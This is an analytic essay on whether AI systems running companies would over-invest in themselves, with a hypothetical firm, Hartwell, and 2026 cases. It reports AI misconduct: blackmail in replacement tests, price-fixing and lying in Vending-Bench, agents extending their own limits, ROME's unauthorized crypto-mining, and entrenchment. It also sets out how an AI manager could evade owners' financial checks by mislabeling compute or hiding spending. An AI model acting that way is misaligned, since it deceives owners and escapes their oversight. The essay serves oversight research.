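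Anthropic published its accounts in 2026, before selling shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. This is a case of prices pushing up the capital share.

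Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion, or about 59 cents for each dollar of revenue, but this includes both research and service to customers. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of the costs were paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, but those payments also don't show how the compute was used.

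Like the shale producers, AI developers that spend more than they earn face only as much restraint as their investors impose.

Contracts signed now may weaken that restraint later. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate of spending, the company would take about 22 years to spend that much. These commitments turn future cash into computing capacity, whereas debt payments take cash out of a company. If customers then needed less capacity than a developer had ordered, the developer could use the rest for research without asking anyone for money.

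### When the improvement is the product

AI developers have a good defense for spending heavily on research, since customers pay for better models. A developer that stopped training would soon be selling an outdated product. The falling share of OpenAI's compute that goes to research fits this explanation, because compute for customers grew even faster than compute for research as more people paid.

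This defense would justify any amount of spending. Every experiment might lead to a better product, so a developer could defend an excessive research budget in the same way as a sensible one. Outsiders also can't value research as Picchi valued oil exploration, because it has no equivalent of barrels of oil. A new model's revenue depends on the model, the sales effort and the computing available to run it, and nobody knows how much the company would have earned with the old one.

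Some developers also have purposes other than profit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial stake can elect most of its directors. Safety research that never earns its cost of capital could still serve the company's stated purpose well, so a shareholder and a trustee might disagree about whether the research budget was too large.

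Hartwell can't use this defense as easily. Its customers buy delivery routes, so shareholders can ask whether a better planning system produced cheaper routes or more customers. An improvement that only makes the agents better at running Hartwell is harder to defend. A company that sells its agents would not have to make that distinction.

### Why a change is more informative than a level

Companies classify their compute differently, so a research share of 60 percent at one may be equivalent to 45 percent at another. If a company applies the same rules every year, most of these differences won't affect the trend in its own share. An owner can then ask what changed and whether the company's explanation fits.

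The explanation matters because efficiency can change the share by itself. Suppose Hartwell splits its mixed work in half, so that 30 million of its 50 million chip-hours go to customers' routes and 15 million to improving its own systems. A new method then halves the computing each route needs, which frees 15 million hours:

| Use of the freed hours | Total hours | Hours spent on improvement | Self-investment share |
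|---|---|---|---|
| Hartwell gives up the capacity | 35 million | 15 million | 43% |
| Hartwell serves more customers | 50 million | 15 million | 30% |
| Hartwell improves its own systems | 50 million | 30 million | 60% |

The freed computing hours are like free cash flow. If there are no new customers to serve and no improvements worth making, a loyal manager would sell the spare machines or stop renting them. But doing so would raise the share from 30 to 43 percent, which looks like a warning sign. Owners therefore need to know the number of hours as well as the share, and where the freed hours went.

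OpenAI has published an example of compute moving from one use to another. In August 2026, it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted where the model could run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to Astra in one kind of training fell by a further 59.2 percent, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

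OpenAI said researchers had found other uses for the compute. Jensen's managers likewise found other uses for surplus cash, although OpenAI's machines were already available and leaving them idle could have been more wasteful. OpenAI gave a date and a cause that account for the shift, so it is not suspicious in itself. Owners would have more reason to investigate if a company moved that much compute toward its own systems with no new restriction, price change or loss of customers to explain it.

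A trend won't reveal overspending by a company that has always spent too much on itself, because its line will be flat. Titman, Wei and Xie's measure of abnormal investment has the same weakness. Managers can also distort the trend by relabeling jobs. If Hartwell changes its categories, shareholders should ask for one year's figures under both the old and new rules.

### Who can see the figures

AI companies can measure how much compute and capital they spend on their own systems. Chan and colleagues think developers probably track compute meticulously, because they have to plan and pay for it, and suggest that software could label each computing job and each agent's log by purpose. They recommend that governments collect data on compute distribution and capital share confidentially, and perhaps publish only industry totals, since rivals could learn a great deal from the figures. Many leading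 developers stopped disclosing the compute behind their main training runs in 2024.

Outsiders can make only rough estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between about 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That range is so wide that nobody outside would notice if the lab moved a tenth of its chips from customers to research.

Suppliers can see some of what the public can't. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of AI systems operating outside human control, including agents that an institution deploys legitimately but that then drift beyond what it intended. They rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as easy to monitor but only moderately revealing, and they have not tested their methods on real cases. They also point out that the cloud companies that see AI systems' network traffic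 are not the organizations that watch for safety problems. A cloud company could tell from its billing that Hartwell had doubled its spending on computing, but not whether Hartwell used the extra hours to plan routes or to improve the planner.

Even invited inspectors may not get the data. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extensive outside assessment so far, which the evaluator METR carried out at Anthropic. The published version left out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check of how much compute went to safety work was dropped partway through.

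### When agents decide where the compute goes

For now, people mostly decide what share of its resources an AI organization spends on research. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning was a minimal part of its coding agents' output.

Agents are nevertheless doing much more of the work. OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in mid-August and 5.7 by November, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and Epoch AI found that such spending had recently been doubling about every month. Growth in this internal inference counts as self-investment even if the money is very well spent.

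At Anthropic, agents write more than 90 percent of the new code. They led 26 percent of research and engineering work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. An agent leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. Pistillo and colleagues divide the handover to agents into work, review and decisions, and find that decisions have been handed over least. They expect companies to start delegating those too, because once agents do everything else, waiting for a person becomes the slowest step.

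If agents come to allocate research compute, the self-investment share will reflect a system's own choice of how much to spend on its successors. The system may also label the jobs from which owners calculate the share. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent, one whose aims differ from its developer's, could spend compute on research against the company's interests, such as improving its own hacking skills to get around safeguards. They propose that companies report how much compute agents can allocate to experiments on their own. At Hartwell, where the AI system sets the budget, that figure is nearly all 50 million chip-hours.

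Requiring human approval may not change much. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favor. They suggest testing approvers with proposals that contain deliberate flaws and counting how many the approvers reject. Hartwell's shareholders could have an outside auditor add a flawed proposal to the papers for the next board meeting, such as a request for $5 million of servers that no customers would use. If the board approved it, its approval of the $55 million purchase would be poor evidence that anyone had examined that purchase.

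## Would an AI manager have a reason to build an empire?

Hartwell's AI system controls nearly all of the company's computing, which lets it overspend but doesn't give it a reason to. Jensen thought human managers had personal reasons to overspend, mainly power and pay. An AI system isn't paid, so the worry depends on whether something else could lead it to overspend.

### What human managers gain from growth

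Pay is the best-documented motive. Economists have long found that a chief executive typically earns about 3 percent more if the company is 10 percent larger. That could simply be because large companies have good reason to hire the ablest managers. But in 2005 Lucian Bebchuk and Yaniv Grinstein found that executives who enlarged the company they already ran were paid more afterwards, even after allowing for performance, while executives whose companies shrank did not see a matching fall. In 2007 Jarrad Harford and Kai Li found that when a merger left the buyer's shareholders worse off, the buyer's chief executive still came out richer about three quarters of the time.

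The evidence on prestige is more limited. Christopher Avery, Judith Chevalier and Scott Schaefer reported in 1998 that chief executives who made acquisitions were more likely than their peers to gain seats on other companies' boards.

Managers may also expand to make themselves hard to replace, which economists call entrenchment. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1989 that managers favor investments that are worth more under their own management than under anyone else's, even if other investments would be better for shareholders. Suppose Hartwell's planning software works only with its present AI system, and replacing both would cost $40 million. If the system's waste costs shareholders only $30 million in today's money, they are better off keeping the system.

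### Managers who would rather not grow

Other evidence suggests that many managers don't want a bigger company. State laws that made takeovers harder in the 1980s gave managers more freedom to do what they liked. In 2003, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used data on individual plants to study how managers used that freedom. Protected companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones. Wages rose, especially for white-collar staff, while productivity and profits fell. An empire-builder would have opened more plants, but these managers seem to have wanted to avoid hard decisions and quarrels with their staff. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry warned in 2018 that results based on these laws can change once researchers account for court rulings and for the takeover defenses that companies already had.

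Managers may also avoid new projects because each one is more work to oversee. Aggarwal and Samwick (2003), in *Empire-Builders and Shirkers*, built a model that covers both temptations. The manager receives a share α of the company's profit and also gains or loses B for each dollar invested. B is positive for an empire-builder and negative for a manager who dislikes the extra work. If the shareholders would want investment of m, the manager chooses:

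Investment = m × (1 + B ÷ α)

Take m as $40 million, the amount of Hartwell's good projects, and B as one cent for each dollar invested, gained or lost:

| Manager | Share of profit | Investment | Profit from investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire-builder | 2% | $60 million | $15 million |
| Empire-builder | 4% | $50 million | $18.75 million |
| Shirker | 2% | $20 million | $15 million |
| Shirker | 4% | $30 million | $18.75 million |

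Giving a manager a larger share of the profit improves results whether the manager is an empire-builder or a shirker, so better results alone cannot show which kind a company has. Investment, however, falls under an empire-builder and rises under a shirker.

Aggarwal and Samwick then studied the five highest-paid executives at each of about 1,500 American companies from 1993 to 2001. Where executives had more at stake, both profitability and investment were higher, as the model predicts if managers shirk. They found no support for empire-building. Hennessy and Levy, who treated founder-run companies as likely empire-builders, reached the opposite conclusion, but they had only 808 observations, compared with Aggarwal and Samwick's 12,896.

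The larger study is good evidence that the average American manager is not an empire-builder, but much weaker evidence against Jensen's theory, which concerns companies with plenty of cash and few good projects. Also, companies with excellent prospects may both give executives more shares and invest more, which would produce the same pattern without any shirking.

### Which of these motives an AI system lacks

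Hartwell's AI system has no use for a salary or a seat on another company's board, but it also doesn't tire of overseeing new projects. Among human managers, laziness may keep more of them from expanding than greed pushes to expand. If Bertrand and Mullainathan are right that human managers tend to prefer a quiet life, replacing them with an AI system removes a limit on expansion.

An AI system isn't paid, so in its case α has to mean the weight that its training and instructions put on the shareholders' profit compared with everything else that influences its choices. If nothing pulls it toward growth, B is zero and it invests exactly $40 million, however small α is. But if it has even a slight pull toward growth, a small α makes the result extreme. With B still at one cent and α at 0.2 percent, it would choose to invest $240 million, and so would spend all the cash Hartwell had. The shareholders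 can't correct this by granting it shares, because it has no wish to be rich.

Entrenchment is harder to rule out. In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models from several developers in fictional office scenarios where a company planned to replace them, and some resorted to blackmail. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the test shows what they can do more than what they usually do. An AI system could also become entrenched without trying. Agents that rewrite a company's software every week will naturally write it in a form that suits them, and after a few years nobody else may be able to run it.

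So an AI manager probably lacks the motives economists have documented best, but there are four ways it could still come to behave as if it had them.

### A growth target taken literally

Suppose Hartwell's board tells the AI system to add $50 million of revenue this year. The system pays $20 million for a failing delivery company with $50 million of sales and no prospect of profit. This one purchase meets the target but loses the shareholders $20 million. The system made it because the board asked for revenue when it meant value, not because the system wanted anything for itself.

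Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents as business managers, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench that illustrates the general problem. An agent manages a simulated vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that, in one run, it had told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximize that balance. The model fixed prices with rival operators, lied to suppliers and falsely told a customer that it had sent a refund.

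All of this was bad for customers and suppliers, but it served the owner's stated interest, since the agent was scored on the owner's cash. An agent that pursues a bank balance this single-mindedly would presumably pursue revenue or headcount the same way, and the owner would lose. Many boards set growth targets, so this is the most likely of the four routes in ordinary companies. It is also the easiest to block, by setting a target based on what the owners receive.

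### Resources are useful for almost any goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable AI system would try to acquire resources unless its designers prevented it, because resources help achieve almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. On this view, Hartwell's system might hoard servers to pursue an unrelated goal.

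Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in a broad class of environments, most possible goals make it best to keep more options open. Suppose an agent must choose between a door that leads to one final outcome and a door that leads to three. If its preferences among the four outcomes are random, its favorite is behind the second door three times out of four. Keeping money also keeps options open. Once Hartwell has paid $55 million to its shareholders, the system can do nothing more with it, whereas money it keeps could go to servers, subsidiaries or a later dividend.

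In 2024, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list of supposedly universal aims. He assumed, as the argument's supporters often do, that an agent's basic desires are random, and found that rational choice is then biased toward leaving less to chance, preserving one's present desires, and having more choices later. He did not find a bias toward acquiring resources as such. The philosopher David Thorstad argued the same year that theorems like Turner's fall well short of showing that AI systems will seek power over people. An agent that keeps its options open in a mathematical model hasn't necessarily gained power in the ordinary sense. Turner himself has cautioned against using the theorem to predict how trained systems behave, because training does not pick goals at random.

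These replies refute the claim that an AI manager will hoard by default, but a narrower worry remains, which depends on the system's aim. If it aims to benefit Hartwell's shareholders, it will count the 10 percent they could earn elsewhere as a cost of keeping their money. A system with some other aim doesn't count that cost, so it has no reason to let go of the money. The usefulness of resources therefore doesn't make a loyal manager disloyal, but it does make a slightly disloyal one more expensive, because the shareholders' cash would help it pursue whatever other aim it has.

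### Competition that rewards reinvestment

Perhaps AI-run companies could expand even if no individual system aimed for growth. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web", in which companies hand more and more of their management to AI systems and trade mainly with each other. The companies that produce and reinvest the most outgrow the rest. Eventually the web runs without human input, and less and less of what it makes benefits people. Boards go along with this because checking on an AI chief executive takes time. Each board would prefer every company to slow down, but any company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

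Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what their users intend, questioned how fast this would happen. He estimated that if most owners reinvest 99 percent of their income and one reinvests only 95 percent, that owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the share would fall by a little under a third. Christiano added that taxes already move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

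The arithmetic is sound for an owner who wants to spend a few percent. At Hartwell, a loyal manager would keep only $40 million of the $100 million profit, and the gap between 40 and 100 percent is enormous. However, a company that pays out its surplus shrinks relative to its rivals without making its owners poorer. Suppose Hartwell pays out $55 million at the end of each year for five years, and its shareholders invest the money elsewhere at 10 percent. A rival keeps the same amounts and earns 4 percent on them:

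| After five years | Hartwell | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Extra assets inside the company | $0 | $298 million |
| Extra wealth held by shareholders outside it | $336 million | $0 |

Investors comparing returns would prefer Hartwell. But if size itself brings advantages, such as cheaper chips, more data or protection from takeover, the rival could win even though its owners are $38 million worse off. An industry could then fill up with empire-builders even if every board and AI system meant well.

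Critch and Christiano disagreed mostly about what to call the problem. Critch imagined an AI chief executive that satisfies its board at each step while its decisions move away from what the board would want on reflection. Christiano considered this a standard example of a misaligned system and thought the remedy was to build systems that don't behave that way. Critch thought that well-designed systems would still go wrong unless companies could agree to slow down together. Nobody has data that could settle this, because no industry yet consists mainly of AI-run companies.

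### Habits learned from human business writing

Language models learn from human text, much of it by and about people who admire fast-growing companies. An agent told to act as a chief executive may imitate the ones it has read about, who rarely celebrate returning cash to shareholders in their memoirs.

There is a little evidence that models pick up managers' faults. Yang Chen and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 18 well-known decision-making biases and reported in 2025 that it erred as people do in nearly half of the tests, including some for overconfidence. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may do better or have different faults. The questions were also about hypothetical choices, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would spend a real budget. The best evidence on that comes from the few businesses that AI systems have actually run.

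### What AI managers have done with money

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, which Anthropic set up with Andon Labs and put its own Claude model in charge of. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces the opening instructions, which told the agent to make a profit, warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and told it not to order far more than the vending machine could hold. The shop lost money, and staff talked the agent into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

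For the next phase, Anthropic installed newer models and better tools, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and ended one message to the shopkeeping agent with "Execute with discipline. Build the empire." At the time, the business consisted of a small fridge and had taken in $2,649.20. The message also misstated the gap to the target by about $64.

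The chief executive's actions were much less imperial than its writing. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspected that most of the trouble came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act more like a friend than a merchant. It also concluded that the shop may have become mostly profitable in spite of its chief executive, and gave more credit to procedures that forced the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times. The shop did expand to New York and London, but only because Anthropic decided to include employees there who felt left out.

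Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs opened AI-run stores and cafés within a year of the first machine. Its San Francisco store, Andon Market, opened in 2026 under an agent called Luna, which had a budget of $100,000 and instructions to work proactively around the clock. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that about $62,000 remained after four months. The store had taken in about $25,000 from 800 sales, while Luna's own computing had cost about $26,000. Luna also wanted to sell everything without price tags and have customers phone to ask for prices, until the human staff overruled it.

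People remain closely involved in running Luna's store. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found that humans still had to approve Luna's decisions, and a clerk who felt that he was almost running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pandey adds that agents like Luna have difficulty acting without direct prompts. This passivity looks like the quiet life, although a wish for an easy time can't be the cause.

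In Stockholm, an Andon Labs agent called Mona runs a café that has had similar trouble. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's computing costs at least as much as the café earns. An owner who saw only the invoices might wonder why the café was stockpiling food, when Mona had simply made a mistake.

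Skyfall AI's Steve-001, a network of agents that runs three small digital businesses, comes closest to Hartwell. In July 2026 the company planned to buy one business for up to $1 million and let its AI handle everything from pricing to finance, with people keeping only legal and regulatory duties. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that the target was to double revenue within six months. By November one business had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7 percent, according to Stanciuc, while another was still 3 percent below its level when Skyfall bought it. The third was too new to judge. The target and the 127.7 percent are both for revenue, not profit, so they don't show how much the growth cost.

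An owner's rules limit what Steve can do. According to Skyfall AI, software checks each decision before it takes effect, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner could let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 but hold larger ones for approval. Steve also rewrites its own code and procedures under the same rules. After two of its agents kept handing the same website update back and forth, it gave a coordinating agent the job of settling such disputes. The owner bought the system partly for this kind of self-investment.

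The table sets the four cases side by side:

| Business | What people asked for | What people still did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Profit, then sales targets set by an AI chief executive | Checked purchases, stocked shelves, undid bad deals | Losses at first, then mostly profitable weeks |
| Andon Market | A working store on a $100,000 budget | Approved decisions, served customers | $38,000 of the budget gone in four months |
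| Stockholm café | A working café | Made the food and drinks | Fewer than ten sales on most days |
| Steve-001 | Revenue doubled in six months | Set goals and approval rules | One business up 127.7%, one down 3%, one too new |

In all of these cases, people rather than the AI managers decided to open or buy new businesses, including in Skyfall's plan to spend $2 million on five more startups. None of the AI managers is known to have expanded against its owner's wishes. That is mildly reassuring about their habits, as is the fact that one of them talked about building an empire but then gave the money away to customers.

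It is weak evidence about Hartwell, though. Jensen's managers misbehaved when they had more cash than good projects, and these businesses mostly struggled to cover their costs. The agents were also so poor at business that it could have hidden any ambition. Stanciuc notes that in late 2025 human players ran Skyfall's simulated amusement park several times better than the leading AI agents. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a more capable manager with $60 million to spare would be a better test than one running a café with ten customers.

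### Agents that took computing power

Outside these businesses, researchers have caught AI agents using computing resources without permission. In 2024 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, published a system that carries out and writes up its own research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run it kept restarting its own program until a person stopped it.

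A more serious case came from researchers linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Around the end of 2025, they reported that ROME, an agent they were training, had used some of its assigned processors to mine cryptocurrency without being prompted to. The company's security systems raised alerts, and the researchers found that the mining had taken computing power away from training and raised their costs. They described the mining as a side effect of training the agent to use tools on its own.

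The ROME case fits the definition of an agency cost because the agent used resources its principal had paid for to do something its principal did not want. It doesn't show that the agent wanted to grow, and the researchers did not report that it used the proceeds for anything. The repeated launches at Sakana look more like a programming error than a plan. But an AI system already works with the resources it would need to expand itself and can divert them in seconds, whereas a human empire-builder needs months to buy a company.

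### Growth with and without permission

Whether an organization's growth is self-serving depends partly on what its owner asked for. At one extreme, Steve's first business more than doubled its revenue because Skyfall had asked for that, and if the growth turns out to be worth less than it cost, the fault lies in the target. At the other, ROME used processors for a purpose nobody had approved, which would not have been loyal service however its task was worded.

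Hartwell falls in between. Its shareholders gave the AI system no instruction either way about spending the $55 million on servers and agents. Most empire-building by human managers has been of this kind, because boards give managers enough discretion that they rarely need to disobey anyone.

The shareholders could make the case clearer by ordering Hartwell to pay out next year's entire surplus. If the system pays, even after arguing openly for keeping the money, its earlier spending probably came from a vague mandate or a bad forecast. If it instead spends the surplus on long server contracts after receiving the order, it has expanded against its instructions, whatever the reason.

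## Which warning signs would work on an AI-run organization?

Hartwell's shareholders can't order a full payout every time they have doubts, so in most years they would have to rely on measures. Economists built most of these for companies with human managers. The table lists what each one needs, whether it depends on human motives, and how a manager who knows the formula could satisfy it while still diverting money:

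| Sign | What it needs | Human motive? | How to pass it dishonestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained investment | Complete accounts, a share price, comparable firms | Only in the benchmark | Raise spending gradually, or record it as a running cost |
| Asset growth | Two balance sheets | No | Rent instead of buying |
| Deal returns | A share price | No | Build instead of buying, or make purchases too small to move the price |
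| Excess cash | Complete accounts, comparable firms | Only in the benchmark | Spend the cash |
| Low payout | An owner with a claim on the cash | Partly | Borrow to pay the dividend |
| Value per retained dollar | A share price, complete accounts, an owner with a claim on the cash | No | Record growth as a cost, so that less profit seems to stay in the company |
| Self-investment share | Complete records of computing and spending | No | Label self-improvement as work for customers |

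The formulas compare sums of money regardless of what a manager wants, but human motives affect what amount owners consider normal. Predicted cash holdings reflect how cautious human managers are, and average investment reflects both empire-builders and managers who prefer a quiet life. An AI-run company could be far from either benchmark without being disloyal. Low payout as a warning sign depends on motives more directly, because Jensen assumed that managers dislike asking investors for money, and an AI system may not mind.

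Some of the supporting evidence for self-interest would also disappear. Masulis and colleagues found that companies made worse deals when takeover defenses made their managers hard to remove, which suggested the managers were serving themselves. If an AI system doesn't care whether shareholders replace it, takeover defenses won't affect the quality of its deals.

### Passing the tests

Human managers also know how investors judge them, but they usually need accountants and division heads to help them disguise spending, and some of those people object. Hartwell's AI system sets the budget and could also keep the books. It could test thousands of budgets against every formula in the table before choosing one.

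Suppose it spent the $55 million on agent time to improve its own software, instead of on servers and more agents. Accountants would treat most of this as a running cost. Suppose also that the improvements are worth $52 million, as the servers and agents were, and that the share price reflects this. Ignoring tax and depreciation, the measures would change as follows:

| | $55 million on servers and agents | $55 million on agent time |
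|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $200 million | $255 million |
| Profit | $100 million | $45 million |
| Asset growth | 25% | 11% |
| Share of profit paid out | 5% | 11% |
| Share of free cash flow paid out | 8% | 100% |
| Value per retained dollar | $1.05 | $2.50 |
| Self-investment share | 39% | 39% |

The shareholders lose $3 million either way, but after the change Hartwell looks exemplary. Value per retained dollar more than doubles because the calculation still includes the improvements' value but no longer includes their cost. Only the self-investment share stays the same, since it counts running costs spent on improvement. The system could cut that share to 20 percent by labeling the extra agent time as work for customers.

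A fall in profit from $100 million to $45 million would alarm shareholders. A patient system could avoid alarming them by increasing its spending on itself only as fast as profit would otherwise have grown, keeping reported profit level.

An owner who follows all of the money is harder to fool. Everything Hartwell spends comes from customers, loans or new shares, and it must go to running costs, new assets, the bank or the shareholders. In this example, running costs rise by 28 percent while the number of routes stays the same. Customers have their own records of the routes they bought, so the system can't easily falsify the cost per route. It could still claim that the routes had become harder to plan.

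### One set of accounts, two readings

Even complete accounts can't show whether an AI system was following orders. In the years when Hartwell was smaller, its adjusted accounts, which count self-improvement as investment, show $18 million of overinvestment a year. Suppose the board had asked for $20 million of extra revenue in one of those years. The system may have overspent to reach the target, or it may have used the target as an excuse to enlarge itself. The figures might be:

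| | Obeying the growth target | Serving itself |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | $22 million | $22 million |
| Overinvestment | $18 million | $18 million |
| Value per retained dollar | 47 cents | 47 cents |
| Return the system expected on the excess | 4% | 4% |
| Revenue the system expected from the excess | $20 million | $6 million |
| Overinvestment after the board drops the target | Close to zero | About $18 million |

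A record of expected returns can help distinguish an honest error from self-service, but not revenue-seeking from self-service, because either kind of system would knowingly accept a 4 percent return. Shareholders would need to know how much revenue the system expected from each purchase, and whether it stopped buying when the board changed its instructions. A self-serving system that recognized the change as a test could pay out for a year and then resume buying, so one good year would prove little.

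A bill in the Delaware House of Representatives, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would give owners some of these records. It would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), whose legal manager is an AI agent. The agent would have to document every action in a signed record, and the owner could read any record the company kept. During a trial period the owner would also have to preserve what the agent received and produced, which should include any forecast it wrote before a purchase.

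The bill would also presume that an agent intended any consequence that a prudent person would have foreseen. This would make it easier to hold an AIC responsible for harm, but it wouldn't help Hartwell's shareholders choose between the two readings, because the system foresaw the low return in both. Quinn (2026) reported on November 19 in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the bill was still a draft. In October, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

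### When every rival has an AI manager

Richardson's formula can't detect overspending that a whole industry shares, and the problem starts well before every firm overspends. If some of the comparable firms overspend by as much as Hartwell and the rest invest the right amount, then:

Measured overinvestment = true overinvestment × (1 − share of comparable firms that overspend)

Hartwell's $18 million shrinks to $9 million if half of the comparable firms overspend, and to $1.8 million if nine in ten do. If many rivals use the same AI model with similar instructions, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so fifty firms may provide little more information than one.

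The benchmark could also shift suddenly. In Lo and Zhao's model, a line of AI systems can prepare for a shock by serving humans, who will then help to restore it, or by investing in its own ability to recover. Both slow its growth in normal times. Once self-reliance becomes productive enough, selection favors replacing service with it entirely. Self-reliance has to be more productive to trigger this switch when humans are good at rewarding the systems that serve them, and less productive when service slows growth more. If industries behaved like this, Hartwell's rivals might go from mostly loyal to mostly self-serving within a few years, and Hartwell's measured excess would vanish even though its conduct hadn't changed. One important difference from the model is that a company's owners can withdraw money from a system that neglects them.

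Shareholders could compare Hartwell with human-run route planners from before AI managers arrived. That benchmark can't drift, but it soon becomes unfair, because cheap agents make many projects worthwhile that used to cost too much. An investor who controls several companies could do better by giving them different AI models or instructions and comparing the results. If the businesses were similar, differences in the results would be evidence about the managers.

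Delaware's trial could produce the first useful data on what AI-run companies normally spend, but outsiders would see little of it. Under the bill, the records that companies submit to regulators would be exempt from public disclosure, though the committee running the trial could publish general results.

### When nobody owns the company

Deal returns, low payout and value per retained dollar can't serve as warning signs at a company without owners, because it has no share price and nobody has a claim on its cash. An outsider could still measure its growth, its cash and its self-investment share, but couldn't call the spending disloyal without knowing whom the company was supposed to serve.

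American law makes such companies difficult to create. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that a corporation's directors must be human. If a limited liability company loses its last member, the uniform act that many states have drawn on dissolves it after 90 days, but that provision is not mandatory, and New York lets a company's own agreement set a different period. *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* argues that Tennessee law may allow one software-governed organization to form another, which could provide another way to create such companies.

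In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal form for companies that AI systems run and humans must own. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, and a public record would name its owners. It would act only through a secure digital certificate. The AI manager holding that certificate could give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100, and each transaction would be traceable to whoever authorized it.

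Arbel and colleagues argue that this would make accumulation easier to see. They expect a capable agent with bad aims to try to acquire money and computing power whether or not the law allows it. If it can do so lawfully, it has less reason to hide, and courts can find its assets and confiscate them. They consider the objection that an agent might behave well only until it had grown strong, and that A-corps would help it grow. They reply that A-corps that benefit from trade would have reason to resist one that turned against the legal order. They also accept that A-corps could come to hold much of the economy, but say governments could tax them and redistribute the money.

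Fagan is skeptical that legal status would end hiding. In his example, a company called Parent, Inc. builds a tool, Orphan AI, that finds unpatented inventions linking existing patents. Told to generate profit, Orphan AI sets up its own firm, Orphan, Inc., which sells medical software based on those discoveries and keeps the proceeds. Fagan would give the new firm to Parent under accession, an old principle of property law by which a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, because otherwise Parent would have less reason to build such tools.

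If nobody can trace an AI system to its maker, Fagan would give it to whoever first takes control of it, and governments could offer bounties for systems that otherwise wouldn't be worth capturing. He argues that making the system a legal person would not solve the problem, because it could create untraceable copies that earn money and secretly pass the income back.

The disagreement depends mostly on whether customers would deal with a hidden copy. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, so they would require businesses to check an AI agent's credentials before dealing with it, and penalize those that don't. A hidden copy could then earn little from legitimate firms, though it could still trade with anyone willing to break the rule.

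Registration would help most against secret diversion, such as ROME's cryptocurrency mining. It would help much less with Hartwell, whose owners already know it bought $55 million of servers and agents. Arbel and colleagues expect surviving A-corps to pursue coherent goals that generally match those of their top AI managers. Coherent goals make an A-corp easier for courts to deter, but an owner wants the company to pursue the owner's goals.

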